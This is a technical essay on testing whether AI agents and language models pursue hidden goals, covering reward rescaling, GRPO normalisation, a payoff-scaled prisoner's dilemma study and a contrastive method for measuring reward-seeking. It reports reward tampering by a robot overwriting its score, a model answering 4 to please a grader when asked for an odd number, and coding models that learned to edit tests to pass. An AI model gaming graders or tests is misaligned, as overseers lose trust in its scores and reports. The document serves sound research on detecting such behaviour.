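A large shift can also make values harder to learn. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) splits the value of a state into a part that all states share and a part that differs between states. The shared part is roughly the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. Only the differences matter for choosing actions. In the paper's example, an agent cycles through three states and earns 3 points on one of the steps, an average of 1 point per step. With γ = 0.99, the states are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the shared 100 leaves 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. An error of 1% in each of the larger numbers can hide nearly all the difference between the best state and the worst. Adding 100 to every reward raises each value by another 10,000.

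In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) added 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks and trained agents with four standard algorithms. Because the tasks never ended, the shift did not change the ranking of policies, and the researchers subtracted the 100 before comparing results. Performance fell in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm. In about a fifth of them, the trained agent did worse than random movement. A running robot trained with the algorithm TD3 lost 96% of its lead over random movement. The agents had failed to learn, but a tester who saw such a collapse might well suspect a hidden motive.

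Reward centering remedies this by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from each reward before the algorithm learns from it. Naik and colleagues trained Q-learning agents to manage a queue, with rewards shifted by −8 to +8. With centering, the agents learned in much the same way under every shift, whereas without it their learning differed considerably from shift to shift. Wan and colleagues found that centering also removed the damage from the offset of 100 in the robot tasks.

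### Step size and clipping

Multiplying rewards by ten also scales up the errors that drive learning. In simple algorithms, the size of each update is proportional to these errors. Sun and colleagues note that multiplying the reward by k therefore calls for dividing the learning rate by k. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, without such an adjustment, very large advantages make updates too aggressive and tiny ones make them vanish.

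Nguyen and colleagues isolated the effect of scale by dividing every reward by the length of the bit string. With 300 bits, the average number of evaluations fell from 2,500 to 2,078. The division changed neither the best policy nor the share of actions the agent took at random, so the improvement must have come from the learning process.

Some training programs clip rewards before the agent receives them. Agents that learn Atari games, for example, commonly receive only the sign of each reward, as Wan and colleagues point out. Multiplying those rewards by ten has no effect, so a tester who sees no reaction has learned nothing about the agent. Adding a constant can erase the differences between rewards that define the task. If an engineer adds 2 to rewards of −1, 0 and 5, they become 1, 2 and 7, and the agent receives +1 for all three. If the program instead caps rewards at 1, multiplying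 0.2 and 0.8 by ten turns both into 1.

PPO clips the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one. For an action with advantage A, it maximises

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

In PPO with ε = 0.2, a common setting, raising the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one above 1.2 does not improve the objective when the action's advantage is positive, however large that advantage is. Larger rewards can make the ratio reach this limit in fewer steps, but they do not move the limit. Multiplying rewards by ten therefore does not make the policy change ten times as much. Many PPO implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which cancels a uniform change in reward scale.

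### When an offset changes the incentive itself

Because the delivery robot can influence when an episode ends, a bonus of 3 points per step made it prefer the slower route. Other offsets can make it stop making deliveries. Suppose rewards are not discounted and the robot has three options. It can drive to its charger, which ends the episode after 1 step with no reward. It can make a delivery, which takes 10 steps and earns 20 points in total. Or it can stand in the corridor for no reward until a time limit ends the episode after 100 steps.

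| Offset per step | Go to the charger | Deliver | Stand in the corridor | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | −10 | −300 | Charger |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | Deliver |
| +1 | 1 | 30 | 100 | Corridor |

Delivering is optimal for the robot only while the offset is between about −2.2 and +0.22. Outside that range, even an exact planner would stop delivering, so longer training or a better learning rate will not restore the deliveries. The engineer has violated the shaping theorem's condition on terminal states and changed the task that the reward defines.

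Reward centering can cause the same problem. Naik and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches a goal. Subtracting the average reward makes every reward zero, so the agent no longer has an incentive to reach the goal quickly.

Wan and colleagues measured how strongly agents respond to the penalty for ending an attempt. Their walking robots returned to a starting position whenever they were about to fall, and lost either 1 or 100 points each time. Adding 1 to the reward at every step would also make a fall 99 points worse if the fall ended the episode, the discount factor were 0.99 and the robot could otherwise walk forever. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 reduced a humanoid robot's resets per 10,000 steps from 275 to about 6 when it was trained with the TD3 algorithm, and from 215 to 2 with SAC. Resets became rarer in 15 of the 20 combinations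 of robot and algorithm.

Part of this was a learning effect. The TD3 humanoid's average reward per step, excluding the penalty for resets, rose from 6.21 to 7.78. The robot trained with the higher penalty was therefore better even when scored with the lower one, so the original training had not found the best policy. An engineer can check any retrained agent the same way, by scoring both versions with the original reward. If the agent trained on the changed reward scores clearly higher, a change of incentive cannot be the whole explanation.

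### Group normalisation in language-model training

Developers often train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the group of responses to that prompt. The table shows four responses with rewards of 0, 2, 2 and 8, before and after two changes to the reward.

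| Change | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 2, 2, 8 | 3 | 3 | −1, −0.33, −0.33, 1.67 | −3, −1, −1, 5 |
| Multiply by 10 | 0, 20, 20, 80 | 30 | 30 | −1, −0.33, −0.33, 1.67 | −30, −10, −10, 50 |
| Add 100 | 100, 102, 102, 108 | 103 | 3 | −1, −0.33, −0.33, 1.67 | −3, −1, −1, 5 |

Subtracting the mean cancels the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. The model therefore receives the same updates in all three cases, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. GRPO also applies its KL penalty separately from the rewards (Liu, Liu et al., 2025, *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*), so multiplying the rewards by ten does not weaken the penalty, although it would under the exact objective.

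This makes GRPO convenient for a rescaling test. Suppose the fourth response earned its 8 points by overwriting its own score, and the engineer multiplies the task reward by ten before the overwrite, which leaves the 8 unchanged. The rewards become 0, 20, 20 and 8, and the fourth response's advantage falls from 1.67 to −0.47. Training then discourages the tampering, while a group of four honest responses would still produce the same updates.

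Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never answers correctly. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this division. Adding a constant to every reward still leaves the advantages unchanged, but multiplying the rewards by ten now makes the advantages ten times as large. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that subtracting the group mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each response's reward with the average reward of the others. That comparison leaves the objective unchanged, so only the division alters what the model learns to maximise.

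Because the cancellation happens separately for each prompt, it can erase differences between prompts that a designer wants. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that scales right-or-wrong rewards differently for different prompts. GRPO cancels this scaling, and removing the division by the standard deviation restores it. *Plan-R1* (2025) describes a similar distortion in trajectory planning, where the size of a reward expresses its priority. A tester who multiplies the rewards by ten on only some prompts may therefore have no effect on training.

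*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. In larger groups, the division moved the policy that training settled on by up to 0.19 in a task with a bonus for varied answers, and the size of the effect depended on the number of responses. The tester should therefore keep the group size fixed.

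Normalisation can also give a tiny reward a strong effect on training. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to do household tasks in a text-based simulation. The models received 10 points for success and up to 0.1 extra points per episode for improving their predictions of what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, these extra points were almost the only difference in reward between the attempts. After normalisation, extra rewards of 0, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.08 give the same advantages as rewards of 0, 2, 2 and 8.

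The models learned to stay where they could predict everything, and stopped doing the tasks. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the extra reward, and the success rate ended at or below 1% each time. Without the division, the models did about as well as models with no extra reward. The extra reward resembled potential-based shaping, but the shaping theorem did not cover it because it depended on the model's own predictions. Genuine shaping could also cause trouble, because Wang's program normalised the rewards of single steps, while shaping terms cancel only when summed over the whole episode.

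A tester who drops the division to make the model sensitive to scale may also change its behaviour in other ways. *GDPO* (2026) reports on a small model trained to call software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct formatting. Average accuracy was 30% with the division and 29% without it, but the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 76% to 0%. Dropping the division also makes the updates smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that advantages shrink by a factor of nearly 3 when one response in a group of 8 is correct, and by a factor of up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128.

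Other experiments found that the choice of normalisation had little effect. *Magistral* (2025) compared normalisation within a group, normalisation within a larger batch and no normalisation, and found no significant difference in performance. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, found no statistically significant difference between the schemes in a 7-billion-parameter model. The training data may explain some of the disagreement. In experiments by Liu, Liu and colleagues, dividing by the standard deviation destabilised training on easy problems, where nearly all rewards were equal, but made little difference on hard ones. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a result from one task will hold for another.

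### Controls for a retraining test

Since training is partly random, the engineer has to compare groups of retrained agents. Wang trained a model with 8 billion parameters three times, changing only the random seed. Two of the runs collapsed, and the third gave the best result of any run that used the real prediction signal. An engineer who trained only one agent per reward function could have mistaken this random variation for an effect of the reward. Wan and colleagues used ten training runs for each setting and a statistical test that allows for unequal spread between the groups.

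The engineer therefore needs a baseline of robots retrained on the unchanged reward. If ten of these robots take the lobby on between 70% and 95% of their trips, a robot that takes it on 75% of trips after a tenfold rescaling is within the normal range. She should decide in advance which behaviour she will measure and how large a change would count, as Wang did by registering 74 experimental conditions and several predictions before the results were in.

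The tester has to tune the learning rate separately for each reward scale. If rewards are ten times larger, a tenth of the old rate is a sensible starting point, but clipping and normalisation can make another rate better. She should choose the rate that gives the highest return under the original reward, after subtracting any offset. If she chose it by looking at the suspicious behaviour, she could hide a real reaction to the reward change or create a false one.

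In tests with an offset, every episode should have the same length. The delivery robot could wait at the door or the charger until step 100, earning only the offset. All three of its options would then gain 100 times the offset, so their order would stay the same. The baseline robots need the same fixed length, because it may change how they learn.

Finally, she should apply the same reward changes to a benign agent, such as a robot with the same network and training program but a reward register it cannot overwrite. If rescaling lowers the suspect's share of lobby trips by 30 percentage points and the benign robot's by 25, ordinary learning effects probably account for most of the suspect's change.

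The engineer can also check whether the test detects tampering at all by running it on a robot she has deliberately trained to tamper. If that robot does not react to the reward change either, she should compare the advantages that reach the training algorithm before and after the change, because clipping or normalisation may have made them identical.

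## Rescaling the payoffs stated to a language model

A tester can multiply the payoffs in a model's prompt without retraining the model, so any change in behaviour comes from how it handles the new numbers, not from further learning. In the broadest test of this kind, a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Han and colleagues, all five models changed their behaviour.

### The game

Two copies of the same model play suspects under interrogation. In every round, each chooses either Option A, which betrays the partner, or Option B, which cooperates. The prompt lists the penalties and instructs each player to keep its own total low. The first number in each cell is the player's own penalty, and the second the partner's.

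| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Player chooses B | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Option A is the best reply to either choice by the other player. It gives a penalty of 6 instead of 10 if the other player chooses A, and 0 instead of 2 if they choose B. But both players do better if both choose B. Multiplying every penalty by a positive number λ changes none of this, since 6λ is still less than 10λ and 0 is still less than 2λ.

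The equilibrium stays the same too. The players know from the prompt that there are ten rounds, so a player gains nothing by cooperating in the tenth. That removes the reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Two players who care only about their own penalties therefore choose A in every round, whatever λ is. A player who also cares about its partner's penalty may cooperate, but its choice should not depend on λ either, because λ multiplies both penalties.

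Han and colleagues used ten values of λ and five languages (English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic). They also told each player that it was cooperative or selfish, which gave four pairings. Each of the five models played ten games per combination, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The models produced about two output tokens per decision, so they did not write out any reasoning.

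### Cooperation at different scales

The table gives the share of decisions in which each model cooperated at seven of the ten scales. The range is the highest share minus the lowest across all ten scales.

| Model | λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.407 | 0.379 | 0.371 | 0.452 | 0.435 | 0.407 | 0.401 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 0.476 | 0.494 | 0.455 | 0.416 | 0.422 | 0.399 | 0.411 | 0.095 |
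| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.792 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.774 | 0.754 | 0.734 | 0.682 | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 | 0.540 | 0.644 | 0.576 | 0.633 | 0.663 | 0.653 | 0.243 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 | 0.440 | 0.815 | 0.809 | 0.877 | 0.654 | 0.865 | 0.636 |

Random variation alone would make every range larger than zero, so Han and colleagues used a permutation test to estimate how large the range would be if scale had no effect. They shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the range each time. They kept each game's decisions together because those decisions depend on one another. For four models, no shuffle gave a range as large as the real one, so the p-value was 1/2,001, or 0.0005. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the p-value was 0.0025, which means about 4 of the 2,000 shuffles gave a range at least as large as the real one. A repeat of the Gemini games at four scales gave cooperation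 rates within 0.038 of the originals.

Rescaling the payoffs changed cooperation in different directions for different models. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 cooperated least at the smallest scale, while Qwen3 cooperated somewhat less as the penalties grew. Averaging the five models hides much of this variation, because the averaged results have a range of 0.154 while the individual models' ranges average 0.249. Without Grok, the shared effect is no longer statistically significant, although cooperation still varies with scale in each of the other four models.

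Most of the models reacted to the payoff scale on the opening move, before they had seen their partner do anything. Grok's cooperation on that move varied by 0.762 across the scales and Gemini's by 0.367, while Qwen3's varied by only 0.050. The scale effect therefore can't come only from how a game develops.

### Selfish players that cooperate more

The line about the player's character had a surprising effect. The table shows cooperation by players told they were cooperative minus cooperation by players told they were selfish. No number in the penalty table exceeds 1 at the two smallest scales.

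| Model | λ = 0.01 and 0.1 | λ = 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.222 | +0.207 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −0.456 | +0.224 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −0.135 | +0.018 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.441 | −0.303 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −0.911 | −0.679 |

At small stakes, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Claude and Gemini reversed this pattern at larger stakes, but Grok and Qwen3 showed it at every stake level. Han and colleagues suggest that Grok and Qwen3 may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the interrogators.

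A model that mistook the penalties for rewards would also reverse its choices. If it were selfish, it would choose B, which brings it 10 instead of 6 or 2 instead of 0, and the experimenters would record this as cooperation. If it were generous, it would choose A, which gives its partner 6 instead of 0 or 10 instead of 2. This is a conjecture, because Han and colleagues did not test whether the models understood the dilemma.

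A smaller experiment by several of the same researchers gives some support for this. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models in English and Vietnamese, with payoffs scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. The paper reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to maximise its penalties when it played in Vietnamese at the smallest scale. As the payoffs shrank, GPT-4o became more selfish and Mistral Large became less selfish, so older models can also shift in opposite directions.

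The Arabic and Chinese prompts in the larger experiment can cause the same confusion at every scale, because they list penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues kept this wording from the earlier templates they used. Differences between languages may therefore come from the wording. These differences are large, with Grok's range at 0.855 in English and 0.381 in Chinese. The wording does not undermine comparisons between scales within one language, since multiplying the payoffs preserves the best reply under either reading.

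### Possible causes

Multiplying the stated penalties is not the same as multiplying a player's utilities. If the model takes the penalties as prison terms, λ changes how long the suspects spend in prison, and in decision theory a sentence a thousand times longer need not be exactly a thousand times worse. If disutility is not proportional to sentence length, the prediction that behaviour will not change does not apply.

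Han and colleagues offer four explanations and decline to choose among them:

- The story and the line about the player's character stay fixed while the numbers grow, so their relative weight may change.
- Models may represent small decimals differently from whole numbers. Much of the change occurs at or below λ = 1.
- Companies train their models to follow instructions in different ways, which could explain why Qwen3 and Grok respond to the character line as they do.
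- Models may have learned from human writing that large numbers matter more, and apply this in a distorted form.

In one small check, writing Gemini's penalties with three decimal places instead of two, without changing their size, changed cooperation by about 0.01. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 in the three-decimal format changed it by 0.096. Trailing zeros are therefore not the main cause of the larger change, at least for Gemini, but other features of the numerals could be.

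Recall of textbook examples might also make a model's choices change with payoff scale. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) finds that a base model handled well-known games by recalling actions it had memorised alongside the games' names. A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma more readily from familiar payoffs could play it differently at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.01.

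People also react to stakes, but in some studies they cooperate less when the stakes are higher. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) found this among game-show contestants. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in Japan in which each person played games with several different stakes. People cooperated more in the games with lower stakes, whatever the absolute amounts. Other comparisons find little effect. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* cites one in which cooperation was 37% at the original payoffs and 47% at payoffs ten times smaller, a difference that was not statistically significant. Grok's cooperation changed much more, and in the opposite direction, even though nobody would receive the payoffs.

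Random choice is a poor explanation too. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) notes that the predictions of logit quantal response equilibrium, the game-theoretic counterpart of Boltzmann-rational choice, can change when payoffs are rescaled. But in a single round, a noisy player who cares about its own penalty chooses A more often as the penalties grow, whereas GPT and Grok chose it less often.

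### Inconsistent choice and hidden goals

An agent with a misaligned incentive ranks outcomes wrongly but still chooses according to that ranking, whereas an inconsistent agent's choices fit no fixed ranking. The difference matters because only the misaligned agent is pursuing a goal that the tester needs to discover, and the two agents can respond differently when payoffs are rescaled.

Suppose a model minimises its penalties but also has a hidden reason to cooperate, worth a fixed amount h. Against a given partner, cooperating costs it λd in extra penalties, where d is the cost at the original scale. The net advantage of cooperating is

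$$h - \lambda d$$

This is a straight line in λ, so the model may switch from cooperation to betrayal as λ grows, but it can't switch back. If cooperating is better at λ = 10 and at λ = 1,000, it must also be better at λ = 100. The same holds when h is negative, and for a Boltzmann-rational agent, whose odds of cooperating depend on the same line.

Grok's results in English break this rule. It cooperated in practically every decision at λ = 10 and λ = 1,000, but in only 72% at λ = 100. In French, it cooperated in 62% of decisions at λ = 100. Mixing the different character lines cannot produce this pattern, since players in all the pairings must have cooperated nearly always at the other two values of λ. No hidden goal of fixed value explains the dip.

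Qwen3's smaller and smoother decline is harder to interpret, because either a fixed reason to cooperate or the interrogation story stated openly in the prompt could produce it. The character line also kept much of its influence on Qwen3. As the penalties grew 100,000-fold, the gap between cooperative and selfish players shrank only from 0.90 to 0.57. If the line were worth a fixed number of penalty points, that growth should have made it negligible. The model does not seem to add up penalties and benefits in the way a search for a hidden term assumes.

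These results show that the models' reactions to λ are poor evidence of a hidden goal, not that the models lack one. These were also mostly small, inexpensive models answering immediately, and stronger models that reason first may be more consistent. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models how much money would make up for an inconvenience. Step-by-step reasoning considerably altered their trade-offs, though it also made the point at which they accepted the money less clear-cut.

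### Adding to payoffs and learning them from examples

A tester can also add to the payoffs in a game. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* calls two games strategically equivalent if each player's payoffs differ between them only by an amount that depends on what the other players do. For example, the tester could add 5 to a player's penalty whenever the partner chooses A, so that the player faces 11 or 15 instead of 6 or 10. Option A is still better by 4. Unlike multiplication, this should not affect a noisy chooser either. The change is safe only in a single round. In a repeated game, the player may be able to influence what its partner does next, and the addition makes that influence more valuable.

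A different difficulty is that models that learn payoffs from experience in the prompt may have a relative value bias. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a task with eight options in four fixed pairs. The model chooses from each pair five times and sees the payoffs of both options. It then chooses between options from different pairs, without feedback. To choose well, it has to remember how much each option paid, but a model with a relative value bias favours options that were the better of their pair. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) examines the same bias in other tasks.

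Such a bias could hide a reaction to a reward change. Suppose one pair of options pays 10 and 20, and another pays 30 and 40. Offered the 20 and the 30, a model that remembers amounts picks the 30, while one that remembers only which option won its pair picks the 20. If the tester then adds 25 to both rewards in the first pair, the 20 becomes 45 and the first model switches to it. The second model still picks that option, but only because it never learned the amounts.

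### Changing the unit and keeping the numerals

To separate a reaction to numerals from a reaction to value, the tester can change the unit. Three versions of the prisoner's dilemma are enough:

| Stated penalties | Size of the numerals | Value of the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 6 and 10 cents | Small | Low |
| 0, 2, 6 and 10 dollars | Small | 100 times higher |
| 0, 200, 600 and 1,000 cents | Large | 100 times higher |

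Changing a payoff from 2 cents to 2 dollars changes its value but not its numeral, while restating 2 dollars as 200 cents changes only the numeral. A model that reacts only to numerals will behave the same at 2 cents and 2 dollars, but differently at 200 cents. A model that weighs the money against some other goal may behave differently at 2 cents, but it should behave the same at 2 dollars and 200 cents.

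Furlong and Opfer (2009), in *Cognitive Constraints on How Economic Rewards Affect Cooperation*, tested rescaled payoffs on people. Changing rewards from 3 cents to 300 cents increased cooperation, but changing them from 3 cents to 3 dollars did not, which suggests that people were responding to the numerals. However, Kagel and Schley (2013), in *How economic rewards affect cooperation reconsidered*, repeated the comparison between 3 dollars and 300 cents using the original software and found no significant difference, whether or not they paid the players. In a separate experiment with standard economic procedures, cooperation was slightly higher with the small numerals, but that difference was not significant either.

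In related checks, language models' choices have mostly stayed stable. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins, and GPT-4 still did not resume cooperating with a partner who had defected once. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) converted prices from Hong Kong dollars to US dollars, which changed the numerals but not the value. The amounts the models would pay for extras stayed broadly similar, though some models gave more extreme answers for some features. Neither experiment varied the numerals and their value independently in a game with rescaled payoffs.

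The names of units can affect a model's preferences. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two invented currencies of equal worth, Tenits and Tanas. The models read that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Those people could have been choosing the larger amount, but the models still came to favour Tenits. A tester who uses invented units should therefore swap their names in half of the games.

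The tester should also avoid making the model convert between units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked small open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy fell sharply when the two quantities were close. When the lengths were nearly equal, which side had the larger numeral and which had the larger unit together explained 76% of the variation in one model's preferences, while the true difference in length explained 2%.

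Even a clear reaction to value would not establish a misaligned goal, since an ordinary response to higher stakes looks the same. The tester can first check whether rescaling reveals a goal that she knows about. Suppose the model plays one round, with payoffs in dollars, against a partner who always chooses A, and the prompt offers a fixed 5 dollars for choosing B. Before that payment, Option B costs 4λ dollars more than Option A, so a model that minimises its net loss should choose B until λ reaches 1.25 and A after that. If its choices do not switch near that point, or switch back at larger scales, rescaling is unlikely to reveal a goal that the prompt does not mention.

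## Changing what a model believes is rewarded

Multiplying the stated payoffs does not change the best choice, so if the model behaves differently, a tester has to guess why. She can get a clearer answer by changing which behaviour the model believes its grader rewards. This affects a model that works for the grader's approval but should not affect one that works for its users.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

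*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives this kind of test a formal basis. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve does, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. Choosing right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. These two probabilities swap if an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, or if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse lands on the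 side it didn't choose 75% of the time. In both cases, a mouse that wants cheese starts choosing left, while a mouse with a habit of turning right keeps choosing right.

The mouse has to know about the change. If someone moves the cheese once without warning, the mouse will go the wrong way, but this does not show that it is indifferent to cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish between changes a system can learn about before it settles on a policy and changes that come afterwards.

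A thermostat does not adapt if someone converts the heater it controls into a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, whose weights no longer change after training. Language models are less clear-cut, because they can respond to new information about their grader without new rewards.

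### A measure of goal-directedness

The definition only sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how strongly a system's behaviour points to a particular goal. They ask how much better one can predict its actions by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random. For a policy π, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

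$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D) - \log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

The sum is over the system's decisions D, and n_D is the number of options at each decision. The candidate predictions π′ are the most random policies at each possible level of expected utility, so they cover every degree of competence.

Suppose a mouse sees the cheese on one side and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is −0.50. A coin toss averages −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A system that cannot affect U scores zero.

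Multiplying U by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the measure unchanged. When the utility doubles, halving the parameter for the mouse's rationality gives the same best prediction as before. If that parameter were fixed, the mouse that always finds the cheese would seem to care more about a doubled utility, because the average log-probability of its moves would rise from −0.13 to −0.018. Negative multipliers also leave the measure unchanged, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 too. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a sign to separate the two cases.

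This measure cannot replace changing what the model believes is rewarded. If a grader rewards exactly what users want, the explanations "pleases users" and "pleases the grader" predict the same actions and receive the same score. The tester has to create a situation where their predictions differ.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, created such situations by changing what models believed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in deployment. A program that learned to steer a racing boat in circles to collect points earned a high reward but was not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a grader. A version of o3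 came closer when a user asked it for a random odd number and stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. It reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

To measure reward-seeking, they set the grader against another authority. This could be the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control that the model has little reason to care about, a fictional European Union law on coding style. The procedure has five steps:

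1. Choose a feature of computer code with two mutually exclusive options. A program can build a list in one compact expression, called a list comprehension, or with an explicit loop. It can put text in single or double quotes. It can catch errors or stop at once when something goes wrong.
2. Describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one option and the other authority prefers the opposite, and a second world with the preferences swapped.
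3. Have a language model expand each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the documents from each world.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each option appears.

The options are matters of taste, so the model has little reason to switch except to please someone. The documents describe only what each authority rewards. If they also described how AI models behave, the copies might imitate that behaviour whatever their motives were.

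Pick one of the two options as the feature to count. Let p be the share of programs with this feature from the copy that believes the grader prefers it and the other authority prefers its opposite. Let q be the share from the copy that believes the reverse. The log-odds gap is

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. If one copy writes comprehensions 90% of the time and the other 50%, the gap is 2.2. Rates of 99% and 90% are only nine percentage points apart but give a gap of 2.4, because the measure gives more weight to changes in a rate that has little room to rise. To keep the logarithm finite, Højmark and colleagues add one imaginary program with the feature and one without it to each count.

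The gap is easiest to interpret for a model that chooses like a Boltzmann-rational agent. Suppose its log-odds of writing a comprehension are normally b. They rise by g if it believes the grader prefers comprehensions and fall by g if it believes the opposite. Its beliefs about the users' preference shift them by u in the same way. The two copies then have log-odds of b + g − u and b − g + u, so the model's own taste, b, cancels out and the gap is 2(g − u). A gap of zero can mean that the model ignores both the grader and the users or that it cares equally about both.

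### Why one authority is not enough

Højmark and colleagues first tried a simpler design, in which the documents described only one authority's preference. It failed when they tested it on models they had trained to please a known authority, because behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

The models' written reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote them. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. Belief transfer can also make a well-behaved model look like a reward-seeker, because a model that learns graders reward comprehensions may reasonably infer that users like them too.

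In the notation above, let e be the weight the model gives to EU law and l the weight it gives to the leadership. Documents about EU law alone should produce a gap of 2e. If the model assumes that the leadership agrees with the law, the gap becomes 2(e + l), which can be large even if e is zero. Documents that give the leadership the opposite preference prevent this assumption, and the gap becomes 2(e − l). This is negative, as it should be, for a model that gives more weight to the leadership than to EU law.

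### Tests on models with known motives

To check the contrastive version, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each copy, they prompted the model to serve the chosen authority in tasks where the three disagreed, and kept the runs where it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that authority were its own goal, and trained on the result. None of these tasks involved the coding features used in the measurement.

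On short Python exercises, the test identified the right authority for all three models. When the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, swapping their preferences changed the grader-pleasing model's rate of using them by 81 percentage points. The test worked less well for the model trained to please users on the other three sets of tasks, where the model's average gap slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and that training moved it towards users on all four sets. That plausibly explains the result, but a tester who did not know the model's history would have recorded mild reward-seeking. Comparing two versions of the same model is therefore safer than interpreting a single gap.

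A more independent check used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks scored by automatic tests. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The table shows how far the rate of comprehensions moved in the grader's favour on the short exercises, averaged over the three opposing authorities.

| Model | Original | After training that led to reward hacking |
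|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

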